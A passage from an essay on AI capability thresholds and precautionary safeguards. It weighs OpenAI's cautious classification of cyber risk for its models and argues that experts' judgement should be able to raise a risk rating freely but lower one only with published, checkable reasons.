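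Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Precaution can also make a threshold less informative, because "we cannot rule it out" may describe a model just below the threshold or one far above it. As models improve and the older tests become too easy, that statement will be true of nearly every new release.

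The direction in which judgement can move a result matters more than the choice between rules and judgement, because even with rules, someone has to decide whether a test worked. A developer could commit to applying the precautions whenever a model passes the published marks, and let its experts raise a classification freely but lower one only if they publish their reasons and let outsiders check them. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-5.3-Codex, when it acted on the three benchmarks even though the model failed *CyScenarioBench* completely. This commitment would be harder to keep at the Critical level, where the response under the 2025 framework is to halt development, because a flawed test could stop a company's work for months. That is a reason to spend more on the tests for Critical, and to publish their marks before a model is close enough for anyone to know whether it will pass.
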